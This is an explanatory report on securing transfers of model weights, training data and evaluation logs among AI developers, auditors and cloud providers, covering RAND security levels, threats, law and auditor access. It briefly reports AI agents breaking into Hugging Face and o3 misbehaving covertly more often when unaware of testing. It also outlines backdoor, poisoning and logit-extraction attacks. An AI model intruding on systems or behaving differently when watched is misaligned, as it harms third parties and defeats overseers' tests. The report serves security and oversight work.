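# Securing the transfer of model weights, training data and evaluation logs between AI developers, auditors and cloud providers

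## What is transferred, between whom, and what can go wrong

AI developers regularly give large, valuable files to other organisations. A company that has trained a language model copies it to machines rented from a cloud provider so that customers can use it. The company may also give the model, or records about it, to an auditor. In this report, an auditor is any outside body that tests a model or checks a developer's claims, including third-party evaluators. A secure transfer delivers the right files to the right party, prevents anyone else from reading or altering them on the way, and ends the recipient's access when the work ends.

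Sending copies of a model elsewhere is in tension with the most basic advice on protecting it. In announcing its study of the subject, the research organisation RAND (2024) urged developers to gather all copies of a model on a few closely monitored systems and to reduce the number of people with access. Each copy sent elsewhere adds a location, a network path and a new set of people who can reach the model.

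### The files

Model weights are the numbers that a model learns in training. Whoever holds them can run the model or alter it. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) explains why a thief would want them most. Training takes data, research and computing power, with reported costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Running a stolen copy takes only the model's architecture (the arrangement of its parts) and enough computing power to answer queries. An attacker might infer the architecture from the weights, and RAND put the computing cost at under half a cent per thousand tokens (word fragments). Those prices are old, but the gap is so wide that newer ones would hardly change the argument. The thief also escapes the developer's control. Justin Cappos, a cybersecurity professor quoted in CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation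 and can lack oversight*, calls the safeguards on a model that people run for themselves "effectively meaningless".

One example will serve throughout. A developer has a model with one trillion parameters, a parameter being one learned number, and stores each in 2 bytes:

$$10^{12} \text{ parameters} \times 2 \text{ bytes} = 2 \times 10^{12} \text{ bytes} = 2 \text{ TB}$$

The developer has to send these 2 terabytes from its own data centre to machines that an auditor rents from a cloud provider. The weights are stored in relatively few files, which don't change after training. RAND considers the size of weights an advantage for the defender, because a copy that large is easier to notice or block on its way out. The advantage is limited, since 2 TB also fits on one portable drive.

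Training data consists of many files and may take up more space than the weights. RAND repeats a rumour that GPT-4's exceeded 10 TB. Developers scrape much of their training data from public sources or buy it from commercial aggregators, so they never had exclusive control of it. Licences and privacy law can still restrict who may receive the data, and anyone who can slip altered examples into it before training can teach the model a hidden behaviour, an attack called data poisoning. A leak also reveals the developer's methods. In *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, a report from the British defence think tank RUSI, Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026) rate access to training data as a high risk for "capability reconstruction", where a rival learns enough about how a model was developed to build a similar one.

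Test sets and evaluation logs are usually the smallest of the three, and they contain secrets of both the auditor and the developer. A test set contains the auditor's questions, which lose their value if the developer trains a model on them. The logs record what the model answered and did, so they can contain dangerous material and show where the model's safeguards fail. Hurel and colleagues rate the risk of accidental exposure as high for evaluation data, training data and read access to weights. These ratings are based on expert judgement (39 people took part, mostly through three workshops), and the RUSI report describes them as indicative.

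### The parties and their secrets

The developer wants to keep the weights from everyone and its methods from competitors. It may withhold some information even from an auditor it trusts. According to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, Anthropic withholds customer data and legally privileged exchanges from the evaluators now working in its offices, and it generally withholds model architecture because they may also work for other companies.

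An auditor needs to protect its test questions, and its conclusions until it publishes them. It is also one more party that others have to trust. *ServeGuard* (2026), a paper on verifying external model components, observes that an audit under a non-disclosure agreement shifts trust to the auditor but does not remove the need for it.

The cloud provider needs to know very little about the files, but it owns the machines. *CloakLM* (Jain, Go and Mahajan, 2026) describes an arrangement in which the developer controls the software on rented machines, while the provider controls the servers, the chips and the connections between them. Other customers may share some of that equipment, and the provider owes them confidentiality too. Weights change constantly during training and stay on a few tightly managed clusters, but a finished model sits unchanged in the memory of rented chips for long periods,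 so an observer can collect it piece by piece.

Every design rests on an assumption about how far the cloud provider can be trusted. Many assume an "honest but curious" provider, which follows the agreed procedure but studies whatever it can see. *Your Inference Request Will Become a Black Box* (2026), which proposes a way to keep users' queries private from the cloud, defends that assumption because providers have money and reputation at stake. It excludes malicious or compromised providers from its protection. That exclusion matters a good deal here, because an intruder who has taken over the provider's machines has no reputation with the developer to protect.

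AI developers rarely transferred model weights in the past. VentureBeat's *Why Anthropic and OpenAI are obsessed with securing LLM model weights* quotes an October 2023 statement from OpenAI that it distributed its unreleased weights only to Microsoft, and that other parties used its most capable models by sending queries over a network. The usual reason for transferring a model's weights is still to run the model for customers on rented machines.

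Audits have since become a larger share of these transfers. Anthropic announced on 15 October 2026, in *An update on independent evaluators*, that it had begun giving staff of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, access like that of an employee. OpenAI followed on 16 November with agreements with four assessors. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes the company as saying that, depending on the evaluation, they may receive model checkpoints (saved copies of the weights), source code, and training and evaluation data, among other things. Assessors may receive this material without taking it away. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes six weeks of work on OpenAI's premises. An auditor that gets all 2 TB on its own machines is therefore the demanding case in 2026, and probably not the usual one.

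Incident investigations can also require data transfers. METR examined the episode in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* notes that METR's proposed method for such inquiries includes reading transcripts. This requires access to logs, but perhaps not to weights.

### The tools of protection

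Encryption makes a file unreadable to anyone without the key, a short secret number. Encryption *in transit* protects a file while it crosses a network, and encryption *at rest* protects it while it is stored on a disk. RAND's list of security controls for weights includes both. Neither is enough once the model is running, because the weights must be decrypted before the chips can compute with them. Protecting them *in use* requires a trusted execution environment (TEE), special hardware that hides code and data from the machine's operator.

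In the simplest kind of encryption, the same key encrypts and decrypts the file, so the sender has to get that key to the recipient without anyone else seeing it. Public-key cryptography solves this with a pair of linked keys. The recipient publishes the public key and keeps the private key secret. Anyone can encrypt a file with the public key, but decrypting it requires the private key. This method is too slow for 2 TB of weights, so practical systems combine the two. The sender encrypts the weights with a new key of the first kind, then encrypts that small key with the recipient's public key. Encrypting a file with one key, and that key with a second key held separately, is called envelope encryption.

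*Attestable Audits* (2025), a proposal for testing models inside a TEE, applies the idea to an audit:

1. The protected machine creates a key pair and publishes the public key, with evidence that the key really comes from that machine.
2. The developer checks the evidence, encrypts the model with a fresh key, and sends it along with a protected copy of that key.
3. The auditor sends its test code and questions in encrypted form too.
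4. The machine decrypts both and runs the test, so that neither side has to show its files to the other.

The evidence in step 1 is essential. A developer who accepts an impostor's public key will encrypt the weights perfectly well, for the impostor.

Encryption hides a file, but the recipient also needs to know that it is the right one. A cryptographic hash condenses a file of any size into a short value, commonly 32 bytes. If a single bit of the 2 TB changes, the hash will be different, and with a sound hash function, nobody can feasibly construct a second file with the same hash. A hash can also identify a model without revealing it. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) deals with customers who pay a provider to fine-tune the provider's model. In its scheme, the provider publishes a hash of the original model before any contract exists, so that it cannot later swap in another model for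 a particular customer.

An attacker who can replace a file can often replace the hash posted beside it. To guard against this, the developer signs the hash with its private key, and anyone can check the resulting digital signature with the public key. Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises* (2026) reports advice from Microsoft and NVIDIA to establish where a model came from first, because testing its behaviour cannot show that the file is the one its developer published. A valid signature does not show that a model is harmless, since the developer's own copy may already have been harmful when it was signed. *ServeGuard* cites work on backdoors (hidden behaviours set off by a secret trigger) that, under certain mathematical assumptions, nobody can detect by inspecting the weights.

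Two channels connect the parties. The *control channel* carries a few kilobytes of instructions and permissions, such as the auditor's request and the developer's approval. The *data channel* carries the files, which total 2 TB. The channels need different defences because a forged approval on the control channel can release the whole model even if no one has attacked the data channel.

### Eight threats

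Hurel and colleagues sort risks largely by what an attacker gains or does, with categories such as model theft and model manipulation. For a transfer it is more useful to sort them by where and how things go wrong, because that is where a control has to act. (Some model theft needs no transfer at all, for example when a competitor trains an imitation on a model's answers.)

- *Theft in transit.* Someone copies the files as they cross the network. With sound encryption the thief gets only noise, for as long as the key stays secret.
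- *Theft at the receiving end.* An outsider breaks into the auditor's systems or its rented storage after the files have arrived. The developer's own defences do not help there.
- *A dishonest insider.* An employee of any of the three parties misuses legitimate access. In 2025, Hurel and colleagues recount, US prosecutors charged a former Google employee with economic espionage and theft of trade secrets concerning the hardware and software of its AI supercomputing centres.
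- *A dishonest or compromised host.* The cloud provider, or an intruder who controls its equipment, reads the weights while the machines are using them. Jain and colleagues cite an experiment that reconstructed a model exactly just by listening to traffic between a server and its AI chip.
- *Tampering or substitution.* The recipient gets an altered model, or a different one. The changes can be tiny: Help Net Security describes an experiment by Pillar Security and Fujitsu Research of Europe that planted a backdoor by changing about 0.02% of a model's parameters. In the 2 TB example, that share would come to 0.4 GB.
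- *Stolen credentials.* An attacker signs in with somebody else's password or access token. In August 2025 Google reported that thieves had taken tokens belonging to Drift, a chatbot that companies connect to their Salesforce accounts, and had used them to extract large volumes of customer data.
- *Accidental exposure.* Nobody attacks, but a mistake leaves files open. Hurel and colleagues put the LLaMA leak here. Meta distributed that model to approved researchers in February 2023 with too few restrictions, and the whole of it, weights included, ended up on the file-sharing network BitTorrent.
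- *Access persistence.* An account, a key or a copy stays usable after the period for which the developer granted access.

The categories overlap. The LLaMA leak could equally be classed as theft at the receiving end, since it followed a deliberate handover. Hurel and colleagues' example of access persistence is a folder that an Anthropic contractor had left open to the public. They call this a misconfiguration, and it looks more like accidental exposure. They also warn that their examples do not necessarily come from audits and that companies disclose few incidents involving frontier models. The public record can therefore show that each kind of failure is possible, but it gives almost no basis for estimating how often auditors or cloud providers lose a developer's files.

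The threats differ more clearly in how far the damage can be repaired. A developer can revoke a stolen credential within minutes of noticing the theft, but the thief keeps anything already downloaded. If someone detects tampering, the recipient can fetch the signed original again, though decisions based on the altered model may need to be revisited. An auditor can replace leaked test questions with some work. Leaks of personal information from training data or logs are harder to remedy, because replacing the data doesn't make the leaked information private again.

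Copied weights are the worst case because the developer cannot find every copy, and changing its passwords or keys has no effect on a readable file on someone else's disk. By 2024, RAND already counted at least one leading model, and arguably two, as "irreversibly leaked". If the stolen copy is encrypted, changing the key afterward protects only the developer's copy. The thief's copy still opens with the old key, which must stay secret for as long as the model is worth stealing.

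## Setting the level of protection

Before choosing controls, a developer has to decide which attackers a transfer should withstand. An encrypted connection and a good password may be enough against a hobbyist but are far from enough against a foreign intelligence service. Defending every transfer against an intelligence service would make most audits impractical. The decision depends on who might want the files, what the files are worth to them, and how much harm a leak would do.

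### Five attackers, five levels

The usual terms for levels of protection come from RAND's 2024 study. It sorts attacks into five operational capacity classes (OC1 to OC5) by the people, time and money behind them. It also defines five security levels (SL1 to SL5), each as the protection a system needs against the class with the same number. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore et al., 2026) reproduces the full definitions of the attackers. In the table, the figures for each class are rough upper limits, and the last column lists the RAND measures that matter most when transferring weights.

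| Level | Attacker it should stop | Size of the operation | Measures that bear on a transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person with limited expertise, several days, $1,000 | Sensitive data stay inside the organisation; best-effort encryption |
| SL2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | One capable person, several weeks, $10,000 | No transport over public or unencrypted channels; keys in a key management system; monitoring of copies; reviews of vendors' security |
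| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, several months, $1 million; or an employee with access | Few, centrally managed stores on dedicated devices; approval by more than one person; suppliers as secure as the organisation |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state agencies | 100 people, a year, $10 million, with state resources | Trusted execution environments for weights in use; hardware limits on the rate of output |
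| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 people, several years, $1 billion, with expertise years ahead of the public | Storage on a completely isolated network; strict limits on any outside connection |

The levels are cumulative, so SL3 includes everything in SL1 and SL2. RAND also asks for independent layers of defence, in case one fails: two at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5. Its definitions are more cautious at the higher levels. An SL3 system "can likely thwart" its attackers, while an SL5 system "could plausibly be claimed" to thwart most of its attackers.

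RAND listed 38 attack vectors (ways of getting at the weights) in nine categories to decide which measures belong at which level. Experts scored how feasible each vector was for each class of attacker, from 1 (low) to 5 (high), against an average technology company with ordinary defences. RAND then put the defence against each vector at the lowest level whose attacker scored above 1 for that vector. Eight of the 38 vectors were probably infeasible for the three weaker classes of attacker but feasible for states.

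Several attack vectors closely match what happens in a transfer: extra copies with weaker protection, vendors who hold sensitive information, eavesdropping on a connection, and access that the organisation itself has approved. RAND notes that thieves can steal the weights from a less secure copy even if the developer's security is otherwise comprehensive. A model is therefore only as well protected as its least secure copy. If a developer at SL4 sends a usable copy to an auditor at SL2, the model is effectively protected only at SL2.

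RAND wrote its security levels for AI companies rather than auditors, and two of its measures are hard to reconcile with an audit on outside machines. These are keeping sensitive data internal (SL1) and preventing third-party access (SL4). However, RAND includes "on-premises deployment", where a separate organisation runs the model independently, among the settings that need protection, and an auditor with its own copy is in a similar position. The most useful rule for a transfer is the SL3 requirement that security in the supply chain should match the organisation's own.

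RAND's levels address only theft and copying of weights, not tampering or availability. Some SL3 measures, such as frequently comparing a system with a known good configuration, would also help against tampering, but a high level does not by itself mean that the auditor has received the right model.

RAND's SL3 is a reasonably well-supported description of a set of defences, while SL4 is closer to an informed guess about what would be enough. RAND interviewed 32 experts, including government security staff and senior people at AI companies, and looked for real examples of each attack vector. It did not test whole systems against the attackers each level is meant to stop. The experts largely agreed on SL1 and SL2, differed over details of SL3, and disagreed fundamentally about SL4 and SL5. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop every attacker, and others thought no system could seriously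 hinder the most capable states.

### Value and harm

An attacker's budget and the value of the files give a first idea of which classes to worry about. If an attack costs $C$, succeeds with probability $p$ and yields something worth $V$, it pays on average when

$$pV > C, \quad \text{that is, when} \quad p > \frac{C}{V}$$

Suppose the 2 TB of weights are worth $100 million to a thief, which is in the range of the training costs quoted earlier. A $1 million OC3 operation breaks even with a 1% chance of success, and a $10 million operation with a 10% chance. A $1 billion operation would lose money even if it succeeded, so a state would need a strategic reason to mount one.

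This probably understates the danger from states. RAND points out that states reuse tools and infrastructure, so each additional operation costs them far less than one built from scratch. RAND's feasibility scores are also for a single operation, while states can try repeatedly. It estimates that each of the leading cyber powers can run more than 100 OC4 operations a year. If one attempt had a 5% chance of success (an invented figure), ten independent attempts would have a $1 - 0.95^{10}$, or about 40%, chance of succeeding at least once.

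The harm a theft could cause is separate from price. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that stolen weights work at once, whereas a stolen training method is useful only to an organisation with the computing power, data and engineers to apply it, although a thief without these could sell it to someone who has them. They therefore allow different levels of protection for different assets, such as SL4 for a company's weights and the equivalent of SL2 for its methods.

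The same reasoning applies to the other files in an audit. A log that records a working way around a released model's safeguards is dangerous because anyone with an account can use it, even without the hardware to run the model. A log of failed arithmetic questions needs much less protection. The five-level scale for weights has no equivalent for logs or training data. *AI Security Guide and Risk Assessment Tool* (Hodgson, Schwindt et al., 2026) recommends layered safeguards in proportion to the risk at each phase of an AI system's life, which is sensible but leaves the developer to judge what is proportionate.

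The level of protection also depends on which version of the model is shared. Auditors often want one without its safeguards, because refusals can hide a model's capabilities. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a 2026 policy essay on models that companies use internally, lists such "helpful-only" versions among those that may need more protection than the public product. It proposes that the riskier ones be protected at least against OC4 attackers, meaning leading state agencies in their standard operations. By that standard, an auditor's copy could need a higher level of protection than the copy customers use.

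### From a scale to a list of controls

In 2024 RAND described its measures as a starting point and said they were neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime. An auditor that promised "SL3" could mean almost anything. RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)* (2026), published on 25 August, makes the promise easier to check. It proposes 262 controls against 31 attack vectors that RAND considers highly feasible, and RAND designed them so that an organisation could put them in place step by step within six to twelve months. The attackers are the same as before, organised criminals and insiders. (Taking the eight state-only vectors out of the 2024 list leaves 30, close to the new figure, though the two lists need not match.)

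RAND adapted the controls from Special Publication 800-53, a general catalogue of security controls from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Because NIST wrote the catalogue for organisations of every kind, it already deals with outsiders, copies and connections. These are the entries in NIST's catalogue that bear most directly on a transfer:

- *CA-3, information exchange:* an agreement, such as a contract, that sets out how two organisations' systems will exchange data and what each must protect.
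- *AC-20, use of external systems:* the conditions on which somebody else's machines may store or process the organisation's information.
- *SA-9, external system services,* and *PS-7, external personnel security:* requirements for outside providers, such as a cloud company, and for their staff.
- *AC-3(2), dual authorisation:* two people must approve a sensitive action.
- *SC-8, transmission confidentiality and integrity,* and *SC-12, key establishment and management:* protection for the files on the way and for the keys that open them.
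- *MP-6, media sanitisation:* erasing storage so that nobody can recover what was on it.

A common catalogue lets a developer, an auditor and a cloud provider compare their arrangements entry by entry. But an audit can be too short for the auditor to reach the required level. Transluce's pilot at OpenAI lasted six weeks, and an organisation with little security in place cannot reach SL3 in that time. For a short audit, the developer has to find an auditor that already meets the level, provide the secure environment itself, or keep the weights on its own systems.

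Work on SL5 is at a much earlier stage. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a preliminary draft published in March, is also built on the NIST catalogue. The goal is for AI companies to have the option of SL5 by 2028 or 2029 and to be able to implement it within six months of deciding to. The draft covers only requirements that take years to prepare, such as buildings, hardware and staff vetting, and leaves most other controls to later versions. The web edition (SL5 Task Force, 2026), updated on 4 June, is still version 0.1, with 43 controls, and nobody can certify an auditor against it.

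RAND said in 2024 that SL5 was not yet achievable. Its *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) addresses part of the problem by describing purpose-built SL5 facilities for running trained models. Most audit work consists of running a trained model, so such facilities would suit it well, but the design would have to be built before auditors could rent space in one.

### What developers meet now

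Outsiders can learn more from public documents about individual measures than about overall levels. *Closing the AI Security Gap* describes the leading companies as "broadly equivalent" to SL3, but this is an outsider's estimate, and the essay doesn't support it with assessments of particular companies. The essay does cite some measures from a higher level. Anthropic said in its February 2026 Risk Report that it allows only approved programs to run, which is an SL4 measure, and limits how fast data can leave its systems. It enforces that limit in the network, whereas RAND's SL4 calls for enforcement in hardware.

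OpenAI's policy, as quoted in the same essay, requires additional security during development for any model that has reached, or that OpenAI expects to reach, its "Critical" capability threshold, whether or not the company releases the model. The essay criticizes OpenAI for leaving the details vague. A company's formal commitments can also be lower than its practice. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo reads an earlier Google DeepMind plan as committing the company only to SL2 for models that could substantially help someone cause mass casualties. Nevo led RAND's 2024 study, so he knows the scale well, but he compared published commitments and did not inspect systems.

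The estimate of SL3 may be too high. In August 2026, RAND saw a need for a six-to-twelve-month plan to reach that level, which would be odd if the whole industry were already there (though RAND may have had smaller developers in mind). The essay also recounts an incident from April 2026 in which unauthorised users reportedly reached Mythos Preview, a model in limited release, through access that Anthropic had given to an outside contractor. The essay does not report a theft of the model's weights, but the weak point was an outside party with approved access, which is the position an auditor is in.

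There is less dispute about the top of the scale. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* states that current best practice at frontier developers does not reach SL5 and that, without a change of course, AI will probably be automating AI research before any developer gets there. The Institute co-leads the effort to build SL5, so it has an interest in presenting the problem as urgent, but no developer publicly claims to have reached SL5.

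### Legal duties

Developers must also meet legal requirements, even when these are inconvenient. The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models, those with "systemic risk", to ensure adequate cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure. Providers can show compliance by following the EU's voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI (2025). Developers that sign its safety and security chapter must state which attackers their security is meant to stop. These must include insiders and outside attackers without state backing, which is close to RAND's OC3.

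For unreleased weights, the Code's measures include a register of every device and location that holds them, encryption in storage and transport, and decryption only for legitimate use. A signatory may use other measures if they achieve the same objectives. An auditor's rented machines would therefore have to go on the developer's register before the 2 TB arrived. (The Code also has terms on giving auditors access in the first place.)

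California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (2025) works by disclosure. Large developers must publish how they secure unreleased weights against unauthorised modification or transfer, by insiders or outsiders. The Act sets no security level, but a developer that publishes a strict policy and then sends weights to a careless auditor has departed from its own public statement. The Act covers models trained with more than $10^{26}$ computing operations. A common rule of thumb puts training at six operations per parameter for each token of training data, so the one-trillion-parameter model would cross the line at

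$$\frac{10^{26}}{6 \times 10^{12}} \approx 1.7 \times 10^{13} \text{ tokens}$$

or about 17 trillion tokens, if it uses all its parameters on every token. Many large models use only some of them at a time and would need more data to reach the threshold.

Export law concerns where the weights go and who can see them. Under the US Export Administration Regulations, sending controlled technology abroad is an export. Releasing it to a foreign national inside the United States is a "deemed export" to the country where that person most recently held citizenship or permanent residency. This rule does not apply to US permanent residents. An auditor in San Francisco could therefore need a licence for one member of its team but not for another.

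All of this depends on whether the weights are under export control. In January 2025 the US Commerce Department issued the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, which controlled the export of unpublished weights of models above the same $10^{26}$ threshold. In May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying, the department announced that it would rescind the rule and would not enforce it in the meantime. Other restrictions can still apply to a transfer, such as those on companies on export-restriction lists and on military uses, and the department can impose a licence requirement on a single company by letter. A developer has to check which restrictions apply on the day of the transfer, including any imposed on it by letter.

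Under the regulations, sending unclassified technology is not an export if it has end-to-end encryption of an approved standard, no third party, such as the cloud provider, gets the means to decrypt it along the way, and the sender does not intend to store it in certain countries. Handing over the decryption key requires the same authorisation as sending the technology itself if the sender knows that the key will release controlled technology to someone. Encrypted weights could therefore cross a border without an export taking place until somebody releases the key.

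### The level for the 2 TB transfer

Suppose the model in the running example is unreleased, close to the best available, and has its ordinary safeguards in place. The developer protects its own copy at SL3. The auditor and the rented machines are in the United States.

SL2 is too low for the transfer. RAND excludes insiders from the SL2 threat model and calls them one of the biggest risks for a system at that level. The transfer adds insiders at the auditor and the cloud provider, none of whom answers to the developer. The break-even calculation also supports a higher level, since a criminal group with $1 million would need only a small chance of success to make the attempt worthwhile.

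Full SL4 would be better but is probably out of reach. Every organisation that holds a usable copy would need audited hardware, four independent layers of defence and a security team with experience of fighting intelligence agencies. Protecting copies at SL4 would also do limited good while the original stays at SL3, because a state could attack the developer instead of the auditor.

This transfer therefore needs SL3 at all three organisations, with two additions from SL4. The rented machines must run the weights inside trusted execution environments and limit how fast data can leave. Trusted execution environments matter less in the developer's own data centre, which has no outside host. The limit makes stealing 2 TB slow even for an attacker who has got past every other defence. RAND's experts disagreed about output limits, with some calling them extremely useful and others calling them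 ineffective and harmful to legitimate work. However, an audit can tolerate a tighter limit than a public service because it involves far less traffic.

This combination falls short of SL4, and the developer should assume that a determined state could defeat it. If the auditor asked for a version without safeguards, and that version could give serious help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, the developer would then need to plan for theft by a state. SL3 would no longer be enough, and the developer should refuse to send a copy unless the auditor and the cloud provider could show SL4 protection.

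## Deciding whether a copy has to leave the developer

A transfer at SL3 requires a lot of work from three organisations, and many audits don't need one. An auditor may need to ask a model questions, retrain it slightly or read the numbers inside it as it answers, and few of these operations depend on who owns the machine. Before preparing a transfer, the developer and the auditor should settle which operations the audit requires and whether the auditor can carry them out without moving the weights.

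### Four arrangements

The auditor can query the model remotely, work on the developer's premises or systems, send its test code to where the weights are held, or receive the weights on machines it controls.

| Arrangement | What crosses the boundary | What the auditor can test | Who must trust whom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remote queries | Questions go in; answers come out, with some internal values if the developer offers them | Behaviour, and whatever else the interface allows | The auditor trusts the developer to serve the right model and not to study the questions. The developer trusts the auditor with a login and the answers |
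| Work on the premises | People go in; notes and findings come out | Behaviour, internals, training records, what employees know | The developer trusts the auditor's staff much as it trusts its own. The auditor trusts the developer's machines |
| Code sent to the weights | A program and its test data go in; results come out | Anything the auditor can write as a program in advance | Both trust whoever runs the machine, or its hardware. The developer also trusts its own check on the results |
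| Weights sent out | 2 TB of weights | Anything the weights alone allow, without the developer watching | The developer trusts the auditor, the cloud provider and their staff. The auditor trusts the developer to have sent the right model |

A developer can build a remote interface that lets auditors read a model's internal values or retrain it on their own examples, as well as question it, while the parameters stay on the developer's servers. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) call this "structured access" in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* and find precedents for parts of it. OpenAI has let outsiders fine-tune a model (train it further) on their own data and has shown them the probabilities the model gave to the tokens in its answers.

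Such an interface does leak something. In its last step, a language model multiplies an internal list $h$ of $d$ numbers by a matrix $W$ that has one row for each of the $V$ tokens in its vocabulary:

$$z = Wh, \qquad h \in \mathbb{R}^{d}, \quad W \in \mathbb{R}^{V \times d}$$

The result $z$ holds a score for each of the $V$ tokens. $V$ might be 100,000, but every possible list of scores lies in a space of only $d$ dimensions, and $d$ is much smaller. Someone who collects more than $d$ complete lists can count the independent directions among them to learn $d$, a detail of the architecture that the developer may want to keep secret. Charnock and colleagues cite this attack, which Carlini and others published in 2024, as a risk of showing log-probabilities. The attack can also expose one layer of the model, which is a real loss but a far smaller one than losing 2 TB of weights.

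When auditors work on the developer's premises, the developer can use document rooms, escorts and accounts that expire automatically, all of which Charnock and colleagues find in routine use in other industries. It is harder to give auditors enough time. Two METR staff and a researcher from another nonprofit investigated the Hugging Face break-in at OpenAI. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), they first got two days on site, and further invitations brought the total to six. They had so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than that of human researchers. With a copy of the records, they could have kept reading after they left.

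Sending code to the weights is the least proven arrangement. *Attestable Audits* proposed a version of it, but Charnock and colleagues note that secure enclaves (a kind of TEE) still require all parties to be online at once. They also expect that privacy-preserving tools will have to become more efficient on large computations before developers can rely on them at scale. The attraction is a hard limit on what can leak. If the developer lets out no more than 1 MB of results, even a malicious test program can carry away at most

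$$\frac{10^{6}}{2 \times 10^{12}} = 5 \times 10^{-7}$$

of the weights, or one part in two million. (The limit has to apply to all runs together, or the program could take a different piece each time.) The drawback is that evaluators often look at a strange result before deciding what to try next, and that is awkward when every new idea needs another approved program.

Sending the auditor a copy of the weights gives them the most freedom to work with the model, but not access to the developer's training records, monitoring system or employees. The auditor also can't tell from the copy alone whether it is the same model that the developer's staff or customers use.

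### What AL1 to AL3 allow

Charnock and colleagues define three levels of auditor access, based on what the auditor can do to the model, what the auditor learns about it, and how long the auditor has.

*AL1* is black-box access, in which the auditor sends inputs and sees outputs. It includes the model's raw chain of thought (the reasoning it writes before answering), versions from earlier in training, "helpful-only" versions and the ability to switch off safety filters. The auditor also gets the system prompt, a list of safeguards and at least 20 business days. This is enough to look for obvious dangerous capabilities and to tell whether a model is refusing a task or is unable to do it. It is a poor way to find backdoors, because an auditor can try only a small fraction of the possible inputs.

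*AL2* adds fine-tuning on the auditor's own data, control over how the model picks its words, log-probabilities, and the responses of the safety filters. Fine-tuning can bring out abilities that safety training has suppressed. With log-probabilities, the auditor can estimate the rate of a dangerous answer that the model gives only once in 10,000 tries, without sampling tens of thousands of answers.

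*AL3* is white-box access. The auditor can read and change activations (the intermediate values inside the model), use gradients (which show how the output responds to small changes), and retrain the model towards a goal the auditor chooses. The auditor also sees full internal reports and a detailed breakdown of the training data. Auditors need this level to probe a model's internals for signs of deception or deliberate underperformance.

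Hurel and colleagues, who use the same levels in their RUSI report, describe AL3 as including full access to the weights. Charnock and colleagues' own list does not require the auditor to have a copy of the weights, and they suggest that developers reduce the risks of white-box access by providing it through an interface or on site. AL3 therefore specifies the depth of access but not where the weights are kept.

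The EU's Code of Practice requires "appropriate" access for external evaluators but does not define the term. Charnock and colleagues say it can mean best practice, the state of the art or more innovative methods, which they match to AL1, AL2 and AL3 respectively. This matching is their own interpretation, and they warn that following best practice may not be enough to comply. There is also no agreement on what "minimum access" means, according to *Frontier AI Auditing*, by Brundage and others, which Hurel and colleagues cite.

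In practice, time may limit an audit before depth of access does. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reports that SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests what models can do in biology, agreed to five business days with OpenAI's Astra and got four. A copy of the weights would in principle remove that limit, but a developer that refuses a fifth day of remote access is unlikely to hand them over.

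### The case for going deeper

One weakness of black-box tests is that a model may behave well because it has noticed that it is being tested. *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026), by the evaluation company Apollo Research and the auditing research institute AVERI, collects the evidence. In a project with OpenAI, Apollo's researchers edited the written reasoning of the model o3. Its rate of covert misbehaviour rose from 13.2% to 24.2% when they removed passages in which it suspected a test, and fell from 24.5% to 18.6% when they inserted such passages. Anthropic looked inside its model Mythos Preview and found signs of unspoken suspicion in 6.5% of cases. The model voiced suspicion in 0.8%, so an auditor who could read only its words would have missed most of the cases.

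Apollo has an interest here because it carries out such evaluations, and the o3 result comes from one model in artificial settings. But the result is hard to dismiss, because the editing changed only the model's stated belief about being in a test, and removing that belief nearly doubled the misbehaviour. Anthropic had no obvious motive to exaggerate the problem in its own model.

Apollo concludes that auditors need access to raw chains of thought, activations, fine-tuning, and versions of the model with fewer safeguards. If a developer's own testers can reduce the model's awareness that it is being tested, outside auditors should have an interface that lets them do the same. None of this requires giving auditors a copy of the weights. For example, they can edit the model's reasoning through an interface that accepts edited text. Apollo also suggests doing the sensitive work in "protected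 and isolated evaluation environments".

### The case for holding back

Developers worry about more than the weights. Remote access doesn't remove two dangers that Charnock and colleagues point out: an auditor who tests several companies may unintentionally carry know-how from one to another, and a dishonest auditor could use a helpful-only model to plan a cyberattack.

The Access–Risk Matrix by Hurel and colleagues rates types of access against seven categories of risk, and includes "weaponisation" as a possible outcome. The project's 39 participants included staff of frontier AI companies, and other experts reviewed drafts in early 2026. Google, which would itself have to grant such access, supported the project. These are the ratings that matter most for an audit; a dash means no rating.

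| Risk | Querying the model | Reading weights and internals | Changing them | Seeing training data | Seeing evaluation data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model theft | Medium | High | Medium | – | – |
| Capability reconstruction | Low | Medium | – | High | Medium |
| Model manipulation | – | – | High | Medium | Low |
| Jailbreak or safety bypass | High | Medium | High | Low | Medium |
| Accidental exposure | Low | High | Medium | High | High |
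| Credential compromise | Medium | Medium | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Access persistence | Medium | – | High | – | – |
| *Outcome:* weaponisation | Medium | Medium | High | Medium | Low |

"High" means the attack would be significantly harder without this type of access. A rating is therefore a judgement about how much the access would help an attacker, and gives little indication of how often such attacks happen. Hurel and colleagues want data from real audits to refine the ratings.

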